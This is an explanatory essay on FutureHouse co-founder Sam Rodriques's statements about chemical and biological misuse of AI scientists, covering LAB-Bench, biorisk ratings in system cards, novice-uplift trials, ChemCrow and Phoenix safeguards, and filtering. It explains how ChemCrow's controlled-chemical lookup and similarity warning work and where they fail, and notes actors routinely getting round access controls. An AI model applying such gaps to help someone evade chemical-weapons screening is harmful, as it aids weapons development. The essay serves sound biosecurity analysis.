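# Sam Rodriques on the chemical and biological misuse risks of AI scientists

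## FutureHouse and its founding promise on safety, 2022 to 2024

Sam Rodriques is a co-founder of FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that set out in 2023 to automate scientific research with artificial intelligence, starting with biology. Software that can plan an experiment for a cancer researcher might also help someone make a poison or start an outbreak. Rodriques's public comments on this risk are brief, consisting mostly of one sentence in FutureHouse's founding announcement and one interview answer. FutureHouse added a short safety passage when it later released one of its chemistry systems.

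Rodriques received his doctorate from MIT in 2019, working in neuroscientist Ed Boyden's laboratory, and then ran a lab at the Francis Crick Institute in London. According to MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025), the idea for FutureHouse came from his doctoral years. He thought neuroscientists could have all the facts they needed about the brain and still not understand it, because nobody had time to read the literature. Around the end of 2022 he met Andrew White, a computational chemist at the University of Rochester, and the two started FutureHouse, with White as Head of Science. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy funded the first two years. In 2025 FutureHouse spun out a for-profit company, Edison Scientific, to sell its tools.

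FutureHouse says its goal is to build an AI scientist, a system that forms hypotheses, plans experiments and analyses results with little human direction. On its website, it gives the example of its system Robin, which identified an existing glaucoma drug as a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. An agent is a more modest system, a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. FutureHouse's agent PaperQA, for example, searches for papers, reads them and answers a question from what it found.

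Much of the knowledge that such systems handle is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial research and deliberate harm. Knowing how to grow microbes in a tank helps brewers and vaccine makers, and it would also help a weapons maker. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biology, as when a company that makes DNA to order checks who a customer is before shipping. Preventing laboratory accidents is a separate matter. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, compared with working without it. If beginners bake a decent loaf three times in ten with a search engine and six times in ten with a chatbot, the chatbot's uplift is three more decent loaves in every ten.

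White came to the field through red-teaming, which is testing a system by deliberately trying to make it do harmful things. In an interview with Duoto in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, published in March 2025, he said he started around October 2022, when he was "red-teaming with GPT4", some months before OpenAI released that model to the public.

White, one of the two founders, had therefore done this kind of testing before FutureHouse existed, but it is unclear how much of it carried over. He brought up the episode to explain why FutureHouse names its tools after crows, which use tools to solve puzzles. He had noticed that language models gave much better answers once they had access to a calculator or chemistry software. He did not describe what he had tried to make GPT-4 do or what he had learned about misuse. His observation about tools is still relevant to misuse, because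 a model that looks harmless on its own may be more capable inside an agent.

### The announcement of November 2023

In *Announcing FutureHouse*, dated 1 November 2023 and signed by him alone, Rodriques (2023) set out a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research". Safety comes up in one sentence near the end. He wrote that FutureHouse, as a non-profit, has "a unique ability to prioritize responsible use of AI", and called this critical to ensuring that its AI scientists "accelerate science without sacrificing safety or empowering bad actors".

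Rodriques did not explain why non-profit status should help with safety, but the surrounding paragraph suggests a reason. He says there that independence lets FutureHouse stay on its mission even when that leads away from "shorter-term, value-generating targets like drugs or industrial catalysts". Presumably the same freedom applies to safety, since an organisation with nothing to sell can more easily delay or withhold a release. This seems partly right, because a company with paying customers has a reason to ship that a charity lacks. But a charity also wants users, publications and further grants, and its legal form does not determine who may stop a release or on what evidence. Rodriques named no review body, no test that a system would have to pass and no restriction on who could use it. The argument also stopped applying to the tools once Edison Scientific took them over.

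The same announcement has a second aim, which is in tension with its promise not to empower bad actors. Rodriques wanted science to scale "laterally, by democratizing access to science", and in his opening paragraph he promised "world-wide access" to scientific, medical and engineering expertise. This makes uplift a goal. People without training or a well-equipped university would be able to do what they now cannot, and for nearly all of them that is a good thing. But keeping the promise about bad actors requires either a way to identify them or withholding some capabilities from everyone. Identity checks, refusals and withheld features all narrow access to some degree. The two aims can coexist, since a service can be open to almost everyone and still refuse a small class of requests, but deciding which requests to refuse is difficult, and Rodriques did not address that question in the announcement.

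He also wrote that building an AI scientist is a key step towards "more capable and better-aligned general intelligences", which sounds like a safety argument. An aligned system pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Alignment in this sense does little to prevent misuse, because a system that does what its user intends will also do so for a user with bad intentions, unless its makers have also designed it to refuse harmful requests.

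Rodriques cited ChemCrow, an agent White had helped build to design and execute chemical reactions, as evidence that the project was feasible. He also described a "Challenge Book" of tasks that an AI scientist should be able to do, ranging from designing the short DNA strands needed to copy a gene to explaining why one cell in a dataset fails to cluster with the rest. He wrote that no AI system at the time could complete even the simplest of these tasks. The wish to measure progress led to FutureHouse's first large contribution to the study of misuse risk.

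### LAB-Bench and its funders

In July 2024 FutureHouse released *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), a benchmark of 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories that anyone can use to compare AI models. Rodriques argued that most science tests for AI measured knowledge, whereas LAB-Bench was meant to measure whether a model could do research tasks such as finding a result in the literature, reading a figure, querying a database and manipulating a DNA sequence.

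Two of the eight categories, ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, matter for what followed. In ProtocolQA, the model reads a laboratory protocol containing a deliberate mistake, is told how the experiment went wrong, and has to choose the change that would fix it. For example, the protocol might give the wrong incubation temperature, with the result that nothing grew in the dish. The 41 Cloning Scenarios are multi-step questions about molecular cloning, the routine work of cutting and joining pieces of DNA so that cells will copy them. Rodriques expected a trained molecular biologist to need at least ten minutes for each. A question might ask how long the finished strand of DNA should be, which requires keeping track of every fragment and enzyme.

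Nearly all the models that FutureHouse tested in 2024 did much worse than people. Rodriques acknowledged two weaknesses in the comparison. Models could gain points on multiple-choice questions by ruling out unlikely answers and guessing, so he recommended checking their results by hand in an open-answer format. The Cloning Scenarios also took so much work that the human testers often did not think them worth their time, which may have made the human score unreasonably low.

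In the release post, Rodriques presented the benchmark as a measure of how useful AI could be to biologists. He thought that high accuracy on the Cloning Scenarios would probably be enough to show that a system was worth having as an assistant. He did not mention misuse. FutureHouse kept a fifth of the questions private, but it did so to detect models that had trained on the public ones.

The work's main funder, the large American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had a different reason for supporting it. It made the grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, after a call for proposals to test AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy's *FutureHouse Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* records $2,946,250 over two years to create tests of how well large language models can perform biology research and development. Good Ventures' *FutureHouse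 — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development* dates the award to March 2024. Rodriques thanked Open Philanthropy in the release post for making the work possible. Such tests are useful both to drug developers and to people worried about weapons. The best-documented safety money FutureHouse has received therefore paid for measuring what AI can do, and the grant's stated purpose did not include safeguards on FutureHouse's own systems.

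FutureHouse also lists "the AI Safety Institute" among its funders. It does not say whether it means the British or the American body of that name, or what the money was for, and no known grant record settles either point. A separate organisation, the AI Safety Fund, did support FutureHouse. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, which dates from after June 2025, lists eleven recipients who together received more than $5 million. It gives the title of FutureHouse's project, "Pioneering AI-Driven Experimental Design: Benchmarks for Responsible Innovation", but no amount or description. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. FutureHouse may have meant this fund when it wrote "Institute", but nothing confirms it.

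### OpenAI's use of the tests

Within two months of LAB-Bench's release, OpenAI was using it to help judge whether a model could assist in making a biological weapon. In September 2024, OpenAI published the system card, or safety test report, for o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. The card includes results on 108 ProtocolQA questions and 33 Cloning Scenarios, which OpenAI (2024) described as an early indicator of success at wet-lab tasks (physical experiments with chemicals or living material) while it prepared hands-on trials with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

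On ProtocolQA, the older model GPT-4o scored 57.4% and the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. On the 33 Cloning Scenarios questions, none of the o1 models did better than GPT-4o. GPT-4o, both versions of o1-mini and one version of o1-preview each answered 13 correctly (39.4%), and the other version of o1-preview answered 12. OpenAI rated the biological risk "medium" because it judged that the models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but could not enable non-experts to create one, since they would lack the hands-on skills.

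OpenAI gave no expert scores for either test, so a reader could not tell whether 81% was a pass or a fail. In October 2024, a critique on the blog Planned Obsolescence supplied them from FutureHouse's data. Experts with internet access scored about 79% on ProtocolQA, and experts scored about 60% on the Cloning Scenarios. The blogger argued that a test of this kind can show that a model is safe only if the test is clearly easier than coaching a novice through laboratory work and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA was probably easier, but o1-preview had matched the experts on it. On the Cloning Scenarios, o1-preview scored about halfway between the experts and random guessing, but that test was harder, and FutureHouse had built it to see whether AI could assist professional biologists, not to assess bioterrorism. Some weapons involve no cloning, so a model could fail these questions and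 still help an attacker.

The critique shows that the evidence OpenAI published could not support the company's conclusion. It does not show that o1-preview was dangerous, and its author did not say so. The rating mattered because under OpenAI's own rules a "high" would have required additional safeguards before release. There was also some doubt about what ProtocolQA measures. The critique also appeared on the forum LessWrong as *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In a comment there, the creator of a similar test called BioLP-bench wrote that two models with equal ProtocolQA scores could differ by a factor of two on BioLP-bench. Another reader replied that BioLP-bench might simply be harder, since experts and o1-preview alike scored about half as well on it. That would explain lower scores overall, but not so wide a gap between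 two models with equal ProtocolQA scores.

For its *o1 System Card* (2024), published in December, OpenAI rewrote the 108 multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers. It also recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of wet-lab experience to take the same test. The scientists' consensus answers scored 57% and the median scientist scored 42%. Every model scored below both. The change of format turned an expert-level result into one below the typical expert, much as Rodriques's warning about multiple choice would suggest. OpenAI no longer listed the Cloning Scenarios among its biological tests.

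These scores are now out of date, but one of the tests is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) covers a life-science model that only approved organisations may use. The same 108 questions, in short-answer form, are among the tests behind the model's "high" rating for biological and chemical capability. The Cloning Scenarios are absent from this card too. Because a model may have read published protocols in training, OpenAI also uses TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about unpublished procedures that scientists have carried out themselves. It is meant to test tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 48.4% on it, against 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI said it might retire the test because models were close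 to the limit of what it could measure.

FutureHouse's own measurements moved in the same direction. In *LABBench2*, a successor benchmark for which White and Rodriques shared technical supervision, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) report that models have surpassed the human score on the original Cloning Scenarios, though the earlier caveat that this score may be low still applies. In the new version, a model must design a complete cloning protocol, including the enzymes, and a program checks whether it would work. Across the task families that the two benchmarks share, accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one. Laurent and colleagues present these results as a measure of usefulness to researchers and do not discuss misuse in the main text. They also list wet-lab execution among the parts of real research that their tasks leave out, and OpenAI's case in 2024 had rested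 on hands-on skill.

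## Rodriques on biosecurity in March 2025, and the evidence since

Rodriques also pointed to hands-on work when he spoke about misuse himself. His fullest known statement is a six-sentence answer in an interview that he and White gave to Duoto, which Asimov Press published on 19 March 2025. Asked which misleading assumptions people make about FutureHouse, Rodriques first said that many people wrongly think it concentrates on laboratory automation. He then brought up biosecurity unprompted. He said that some people assume FutureHouse is building something dangerous, and that he likes to answer that "fundamentally in biology, you have to bring things into the world". He called biosecurity "always a challenging question", because FutureHouse hopes to treat illness by altering human biology, and anyone with that power can "also create things that are very dangerous". He ended by saying, "We think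 about it a lot."

Rodriques gave a reason to think people overstate the danger, but also admitted that the danger comes with the goal. He did not say how he weighs one against the other or what all the thinking had led to, and he mentioned no safeguard, test or policy that would back up his 2023 promise about bad actors. Duoto next asked how FutureHouse's automation work was going, and misuse did not come up again. Asimov Press edited the interview for brevity, so Rodriques may have said more than it printed. The answer also covers only biology and does not mention chemical weapons, although White had already helped to build a chemistry agent.

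Rodriques speaks and writes often, so he may have discussed misuse in other interviews, talks or essays from 2025 or 2026, but none has been found. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes high-impact technologies, released a 14-minute talk by him five days before the interview appeared. The episode description, Foresight Institute's *Sam Rodriques* (2025), covers his career and the plan for an AI scientist but does not mention misuse, which is weak evidence that the talk does not discuss it either.

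### The argument from physical work

That biology requires physical work is hardly in dispute. Whether it answers the worry about FutureHouse depends on some further steps, most of which the reader has to supply. Spelled out, the argument would run like this:

1. AI systems like FutureHouse's supply the thinking behind an experiment. Rodriques says this elsewhere in the interview, where he describes his aim as "the cognition layer that goes on top of the actual experiments".
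2. Anyone who wants to do harm with biology has to do physical work. Rodriques says nearly this, but about biology in general, and leaves the listener to apply it to weapons.
3. The physical work stays hard even with AI's help. He does not say this in his answer on biosecurity, though some of his remarks about robots support it.
4. AI systems therefore add only limited risk. He never says this. It is the natural reading only because he offers the point as a reply to people who think his work dangerous.

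Rodriques may not hold the conclusion in this form. His admission about dangerous things fits better with the milder view that physical work is one of several obstacles and the question is still open.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) used similar reasoning to Rodriques. It argued that access to information is only one step toward causing harm, because someone must still physically test and release a biological agent. It concluded from the evidence then available that public chatbots did not meaningfully raise the risk of an attack above what the internet already allowed. It also acknowledged that there were no detailed models or studies of how better information changes the odds of completing the later steps.

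Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it looks. Suppose someone has a one in ten chance of arriving at a workable plan and, with that plan, a one in ten chance of carrying it out. Their chance of success is one in a hundred. An AI system that guaranteed a workable plan but didn't help with the laboratory work would raise that chance to one in ten. The physical work would still stop most attempts, but the risk would be ten times higher. The argument is also weakest for people who already have laboratory skills. A trained biologist with bad intentions may well lack only the plan, which is why OpenAI's 2024 rating distinguished help for experts from help for beginners.

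### Robots that cannot see into a tube

Later in the interview Rodriques said that laboratory work is hard to automate because running experiments with robots is "ultimately a sensing problem". A biologist tilts a tube towards the light at the right angle to see what is in it, and a robot with a camera struggles to do the same. He expects AI to match human thinking before robots match human senses because, he said, animals have been refining their senses and movements for some 500 million years, while human cognition is a few million years old.

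This supports the premise that physical work stays hard, but only for a while, and FutureHouse hoped to shorten that period. Rodriques said that "the future is general-purpose robotics guided by AI", and FutureHouse had a humanoid robot at its headquarters. He compared specialised laboratory robots to a car assembly line, where changing the size of the wheels means throwing out some of the machines. Basic research is a series of one-off experiments, more like building a first car in a machine shop, and he wanted machines that could do such one-off work.

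The preference makes sense for discovery, but it also affects the risk of misuse. A general-purpose robot that follows instructions is easier to turn to harmful work than an assembly line that makes one harmless product, unless the robot's makers build in limits. So Rodriques's own organisation hoped to remove the obstacle that he offered as reassurance.

There are ways round it besides robots. Rodriques described the nearer step as AI assisting the people who do experiments, and a system that can assist a biologist might be able to coach a beginner. How far it could do so depends on tacit knowledge, such as knowing how to tilt the tube, though Rodriques did not use that term.

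### A trial with 153 beginners

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues chose these models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and the Cloning Scenarios, the two FutureHouse tests that OpenAI had used.

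The participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled producing a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%), a difference well within chance.

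On lesser measures, AI seemed to help somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, of whom 55.3% succeeded. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance in the full sample but reached it among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

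That interval is wide, so the headline result does not prove that AI gives beginners no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished in either group that, by their calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does count against a very large effect from the models of that summer.

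By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on tasks done entirely on a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although beginners with and without AI did about equally well on one test of long written answers about virology. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the sizes of their effects can't be compared directly. But large gains on computer tasks and small ones in the lab are what one would expect from Rodriques's remark.

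Two details of the trial fit his argument less well. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, a skill the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Most people failed at DNA assembly, but part of the difficulty was intellectual, because participants had to work out which fragments and reagents they needed and the models often gave them wrong ones. A better model could remove that part of the difficulty without doing any physical lab work, and models have since exceeded the human score on FutureHouse's original cloning questions.

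Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. A real attempt would be harder in that it would require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which their participants did not have to do. But the participants had only a four-hour introduction to using AI, and many used it little; 40% never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which suggests that they lacked visual guidance, since a video can show how a healthy dish of cells looks and a chatbot mostly describes it.

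### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge offers little protection and that safety assessments which rely on it create a false sense of security. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, and past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. From these cases they list the elements that make a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can put those elements into words.

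They then discussed a test case in virology with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged the models' guidance accurate. They concluded that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

This goes further than the evidence they offer. Accurate instructions do not guarantee that a beginner can follow them successfully. Hong and colleagues tested whether beginners could, using newer models, and found that they mostly did not. One bomb-maker's success also does not show how many others tried and failed, and he worked in chemistry, which requires different skills. Still, Brent and McKelvey have a point that the trial does not address. Its participants were volunteers on hourly pay who went home after four hours, and it ended after eight weeks, whereas someone with a fixed purpose might persist for a year or more.

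Their example also shows how much Rodriques's answer leaves out by covering only biology. He doesn't say in the interview whether the need for laboratory skill protects against chemical misuse, though FutureHouse later made a related claim, that its chemistry model ether0 lacks practical laboratory knowledge.

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than experts on OpenAI's written test of tacit knowledge, which weakens the claim that models know only what is in textbooks. The score does not show that models can teach practical skills to someone who lacks manual dexterity and doesn't know what to look for.

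### AutoDNA

In November 2026, *Nature* published a paper on AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run it. A planning agent assigns work to other agents that search the literature, choose reagents, design the procedure, write the control code and manage the equipment. Robotic arms move samples among more than 20 types of instrument, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong's AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026).

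The largest demonstration stored a digital file in DNA and read it back without error. It took 11,382 hardware operations over about 203.5 hours, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. In another demonstration, the agents tuned a method of making DNA until its yield matched human experts' published results. They chose each change after seeing the outcome of the last one, without a list of options fixed beforehand.

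AutoDNA fits neither of the options Rodriques had described, an assembly line of special-purpose machines or a robot that works like a graduate student. Its instruments are separate machines with narrow functions, but software describes what each one can do in simple terms, so the agents can combine them in new ways. The system avoids part of the sensing problem by first running the control code in a simulation that tracks the volume of liquid and the position of each container. In one case it caught an instruction to take a reading before the sample was in the instrument. It would presumably still miss a chemical leaking from a faulty part, which Duoto had asked Rodriques about.

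The laboratory still needs human skill. EconoTimes reports that people did only maintenance, such as restocking supplies. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, gives a longer list: people built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals. Turner concludes that the paper does not show that beginners could do dangerous work with such a system, or how much it would help them. The design may also be slow to spread. James Zou of Stanford University, who wrote a commentary for *Nature*, points out that manufacturers use different programming interfaces, so without a common standard every such laboratory could become a custom engineering project.

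AutoDNA does change who needs the skill, because the person who asks for an experiment no longer has to know how to perform it, as long as the people who run the laboratory do. An attacker would then have to get a request accepted, and the protection would depend on whether anyone checks requests. Zou writes in his commentary, which Turner quotes, that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." A simulation that catches a missing container will still pass a harmful experiment whose code is correct. Zou wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, told *Nature* that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause a run. Rodriques's remark still holds in such a laboratory, since somebody or something has to bring the result into the world, but it no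 longer implies that the person with the idea must have years of laboratory experience.

### Anthropic's lower threshold

Models have also advanced since the Hong trial, which ended thirteen months before Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1, the lower, relates to making weapons that already exist, and CB-2, the higher, to making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with expanded biological safeguards.

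Anthropic's reason for stopping short of CB-2 somewhat supports the idea that human skill still matters. Opus 5.5 shares several weaknesses with an earlier model, and Anthropic judges that these limit how well it can substitute for scarce human expertise. For known weapons, though, the company does not treat the difficulty of laboratory work as a reason to forgo safeguards. The rating is a judgement about capability, not a measure of how often a beginner using Opus 5.5 would succeed where Hong's participants failed.

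The cases that Anthropic has reported suggest that beginners may not be the only people to worry about. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company disclosed five cases since the previous December in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses in order to study them. Anthropic said it saw the cases as evidence that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely get round its access controls, not as a sign of an imminent threat from people using Claude. Such actors presumably already have laboratories and trained staff, so the need to do physical work is not much of an obstacle for them.

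## Phoenix and the FutureHouse platform, from May 2025 to Edison Scientific

Six weeks after Rodriques's interview appeared, FutureHouse released Phoenix, an agent for planning chemistry experiments. It was a public version of White's earlier agent ChemCrow. FutureHouse published very little about Phoenix's safeguards, so the ChemCrow paper is the best guide to which safeguards Phoenix may have inherited.

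### How ChemCrow works

Language models on their own are bad at handling molecules. To get round this, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, connected GPT-4 to 18 tools, including a literature search, a program that predicts the product of a reaction and a link to a robotic laboratory at IBM. The model receives a short description of each tool and then works in a loop. It writes a thought about what to do next, names a tool and supplies the input. Text generation pauses while ordinary software runs the tool. The model then reads the result and plans the next step, until it has an answer.

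One test request was to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. ChemCrow searched for a suitable compound and chose DEET, the active ingredient in many sprays. Another tool converted the name into a text code for the molecule's structure that chemistry software can read, and a planning tool worked out a synthesis route and turned it into instructions for the robot. The laboratory's software often rejects such instructions, for example because a step has too little solvent. ChemCrow can use the error message to adjust the procedure and try again until the software accepts it. ChemCrow then asks the user for permission to start. The robot made the DEET and, in the same way, three known catalysts.

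Four expert chemists compared ChemCrow with plain GPT-4 on 14 tasks and mostly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks. GPT-4 did better only on easy tasks that it could answer from memory, such as the synthesis of DEET. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* reports scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. The gap fits White's earlier observation about tools.

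### ChemCrow's safety checks

When a user asks ChemCrow how to make a substance, two checks run automatically. The first looks for the molecule on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals (the OPCW schedules) and on the export control list of the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinate their rules on such chemicals. If the molecule is on any of these lists, ChemCrow stops and warns the user. The second check looks up whether a public database classes the substance as explosive. A separate tool can summarize the hazards. When Bran and colleagues asked for a synthesis of paracetamol, ChemCrow found no match on the lists and gave the procedure with general laboratory safety advice.

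If a molecule is not on the lists, the software compares its structure with those of the listed molecules. The similarity score is the number of structural features that two molecules share, divided by the number that occur in either. Two molecules that have 20 different features between them and share 8 would score 0.4. Any score above 0.35 produces a warning. This comparison was added after Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) posted the preprint under the same title, which described only a lookup. A lookup cannot recognise a close relative of a listed chemical. But a warning does not stop the request, and molecules with similar structures may have quite different effects.

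Bran and colleagues wrote little about deliberate misuse. Their discussion of risk, under the heading "Unintended risks", covers accidents by untrained people, faulty chemical reasoning and intellectual property. They describe even the check against chemical weapons lists as a way to reduce unintended risks. White had considered deliberate misuse, since the preprint cites *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, a 2023 paper he co-wrote. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes ChemCrow's checks as a measure against malicious use, or "dual usage", which is more than the ChemCrow paper claims for them.

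In the 2024 version, but not in the preprint, Bran and colleagues also wrote that ChemCrow "presents risks similar to that of using the individual open-source tools", so extensive safeguards were "not currently essential". They added that developers should consider such safeguards if new tools brought notable new risks.

This is reasonable for a chemist who can already run the separate programs, but less convincing for everyone else. Bran and colleagues note that someone with access to the same tools could probably get the same results without ChemCrow. But they also explain that many experimental chemists struggle to combine these tools, because they lack the computing skills and each program takes time to learn, and they present ChemCrow as a way to lower the barrier for non-experts. If ChemCrow makes chemistry easier for beginners, that includes beginners who want to misuse it. The added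 risk could still be small, particularly if the agent makes many mistakes, but the fact that each tool was already available doesn't make it zero.

By the time Phoenix appeared, a version of ChemCrow was also beyond anyone's control, because its developers had released the code in 2023 with 12 of the 18 tools. Safeguards on Phoenix could therefore limit only what FutureHouse had added, a working service that people could use without installing anything.

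### The launch of May 2025

On 1 May 2025, Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues (2025) announced free public access to four agents in *FutureHouse Platform*, which Rodriques and White signed. People could use the agents through a website or through an API, which lets other software send requests automatically. Crow answered scientific questions from the literature, Falcon wrote longer reviews, and Owl looked for earlier work on an idea. FutureHouse had tested these three against other AI models and researchers with doctorates. The fourth agent, Phoenix, was labelled "experimental". Skarlinski and colleagues warned that they had tested it less thoroughly and that it might make more mistakes, and said they were releasing it "in the spirit of rapid iteration".

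According to the announcement, Phoenix could propose molecules likely to bind to a chosen protein, within limits on properties such as solubility. It could determine whether a compound was new and what it cost, predict the outcome of a reaction, and work out whether it was cheaper to buy a compound or make it.

These functions work the same way whatever the user's purpose. Many medicines and many poisons work by binding to a protein in the body. A drug company wants a new molecule partly because it can patent it, and someone trying to avoid controls might want one because it isn't on any list of controlled chemicals. Price information helps with any purchase. The literature agents are also dual use. Rodriques promoted them as able to answer more detailed questions about experimental protocols than ordinary search tools could, because they could read full papers rather than only abstracts.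 For biological misuse, this ability may matter more than anything Phoenix could do.

Neither the announcement nor SiliconANGLE's trade press report on the launch, *FutureHouse Platform brings super-intelligent AI research tools to scientists* (2025), has a passage on safety or mentions any review or red-teaming of Phoenix. A launch post is mostly advertising, so the omission does not prove that FutureHouse skipped such a review. But the post does warn users about Phoenix's mistakes.

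Rodriques (2025) gave a similar warning in a post on X the same day. He called Phoenix a recent experiment, made "just to demonstrate what can happen" when agents have many scientific tools. He said it was not yet better than people at planning experiments and made far more mistakes than the other three agents. He added, "We want to see all the ways you can break it!" The wording comes from a copy of the post on an unrelated website. Neither the original nor an established outlet quoting it has been found.

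In the last sentence, Rodriques was talking about errors and asking for the bug reports that any developer of an early product wants. In context, the sentence doesn't read as an invitation to red-team the agent or as carelessness about how people might use it. Some users who try to break a chemistry agent will also find requests that it should have refused, but he did not ask for those or explain where to send them.

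Rodriques described Phoenix as error-prone, which is the best reason to think it added little risk at the time. A beginner who cannot tell a good plan from a bad one gets limited help from an agent that often produces bad ones. An experienced chemist could correct the mistakes but needs the help less.

### "Monitor and filter"

FutureHouse first mentioned safeguards on the platform five weeks later. On 5 June 2025, the post *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025) introduced a chemistry model that FutureHouse added to Phoenix the same day. In a short safety passage, Narayanan and colleagues wrote that FutureHouse takes dual-use risk seriously and that they "already monitor and filter our deployed scientific agents on our platform". Rodriques and White also signed this post.

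Filtering and monitoring are different safeguards. A filter blocks something before it reaches the user. It can act on the request, the tools the agent tries to use or the finished answer, and it can rely on a fixed list of chemicals or another model's judgement. Monitoring means recording what people do and reviewing the records, by software or by hand. It only helps if somebody acts on the findings, but it can catch what a filter misses, such as an account whose questions are each harmless but together add up to a worrying project.

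Narayanan and colleagues did not say which kinds of request FutureHouse blocked, how often the filter was wrong, who reviewed the records or whether anyone checked users' identities. The word "already" means the safeguards were in place before 5 June, but not necessarily before the launch. Since Phoenix was a version of ChemCrow, the filter may have been little more than ChemCrow's own checks, or it may have been much stronger.

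Error rates matter because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of a million requests are harmful, a filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly stops 1% of the rest would stop almost 10,000 harmless requests, or about 111 for each harmful request it caught. Many would come from toxicologists and others with good reason to ask about dangerous substances. A looser filter would stop fewer of these but miss more harmful requests. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell whether FutureHouse chose a stricter or looser filter.

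Published rules would at least have settled the question of categories. FutureHouse's *Terms & Conditions* (2023) forbid unlawful content, malicious code and fraud, but have no clause on weapons, chemistry or biology. They date from October 2023 and cover the website, so the platform may have had its own terms. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which governs another set of scientific AI tools, does forbid research or development related to biological or chemical weapons. Such a rule will not deter a determined attacker, but it makes clear to users what is forbidden and gives the operator clear grounds to close an account.

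### The move to Edison Scientific

FutureHouse ran the platform for six months. On 5 November 2025, Rodriques and White (2025) announced in *Announcing Edison Scientific* that a new for-profit company was taking it over. They said that they had received a large number of user requests for higher limits and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest. They considered building a product and supporting customers a poor use of charitable money. They promised a generous free tier and did not mention misuse.

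Phoenix is still available, now under the name Molecules. In December 2025, Caldas Ramos and Cox (2025), in *Molecules*, presented an improved version with more than 30 tools. In their example, it found a way to make caffeine from ingredients that can be bought, looked up their prices, searched the literature for the likely yield and compared the cost of making 10 grams with the cost of buying them. Edison Scientific's software still accepts "PHOENIX" as an alias for Molecules, according to the company's *Overview*. Users need an account and an access key, and the instructions for getting them don't mention any check on who the user is.

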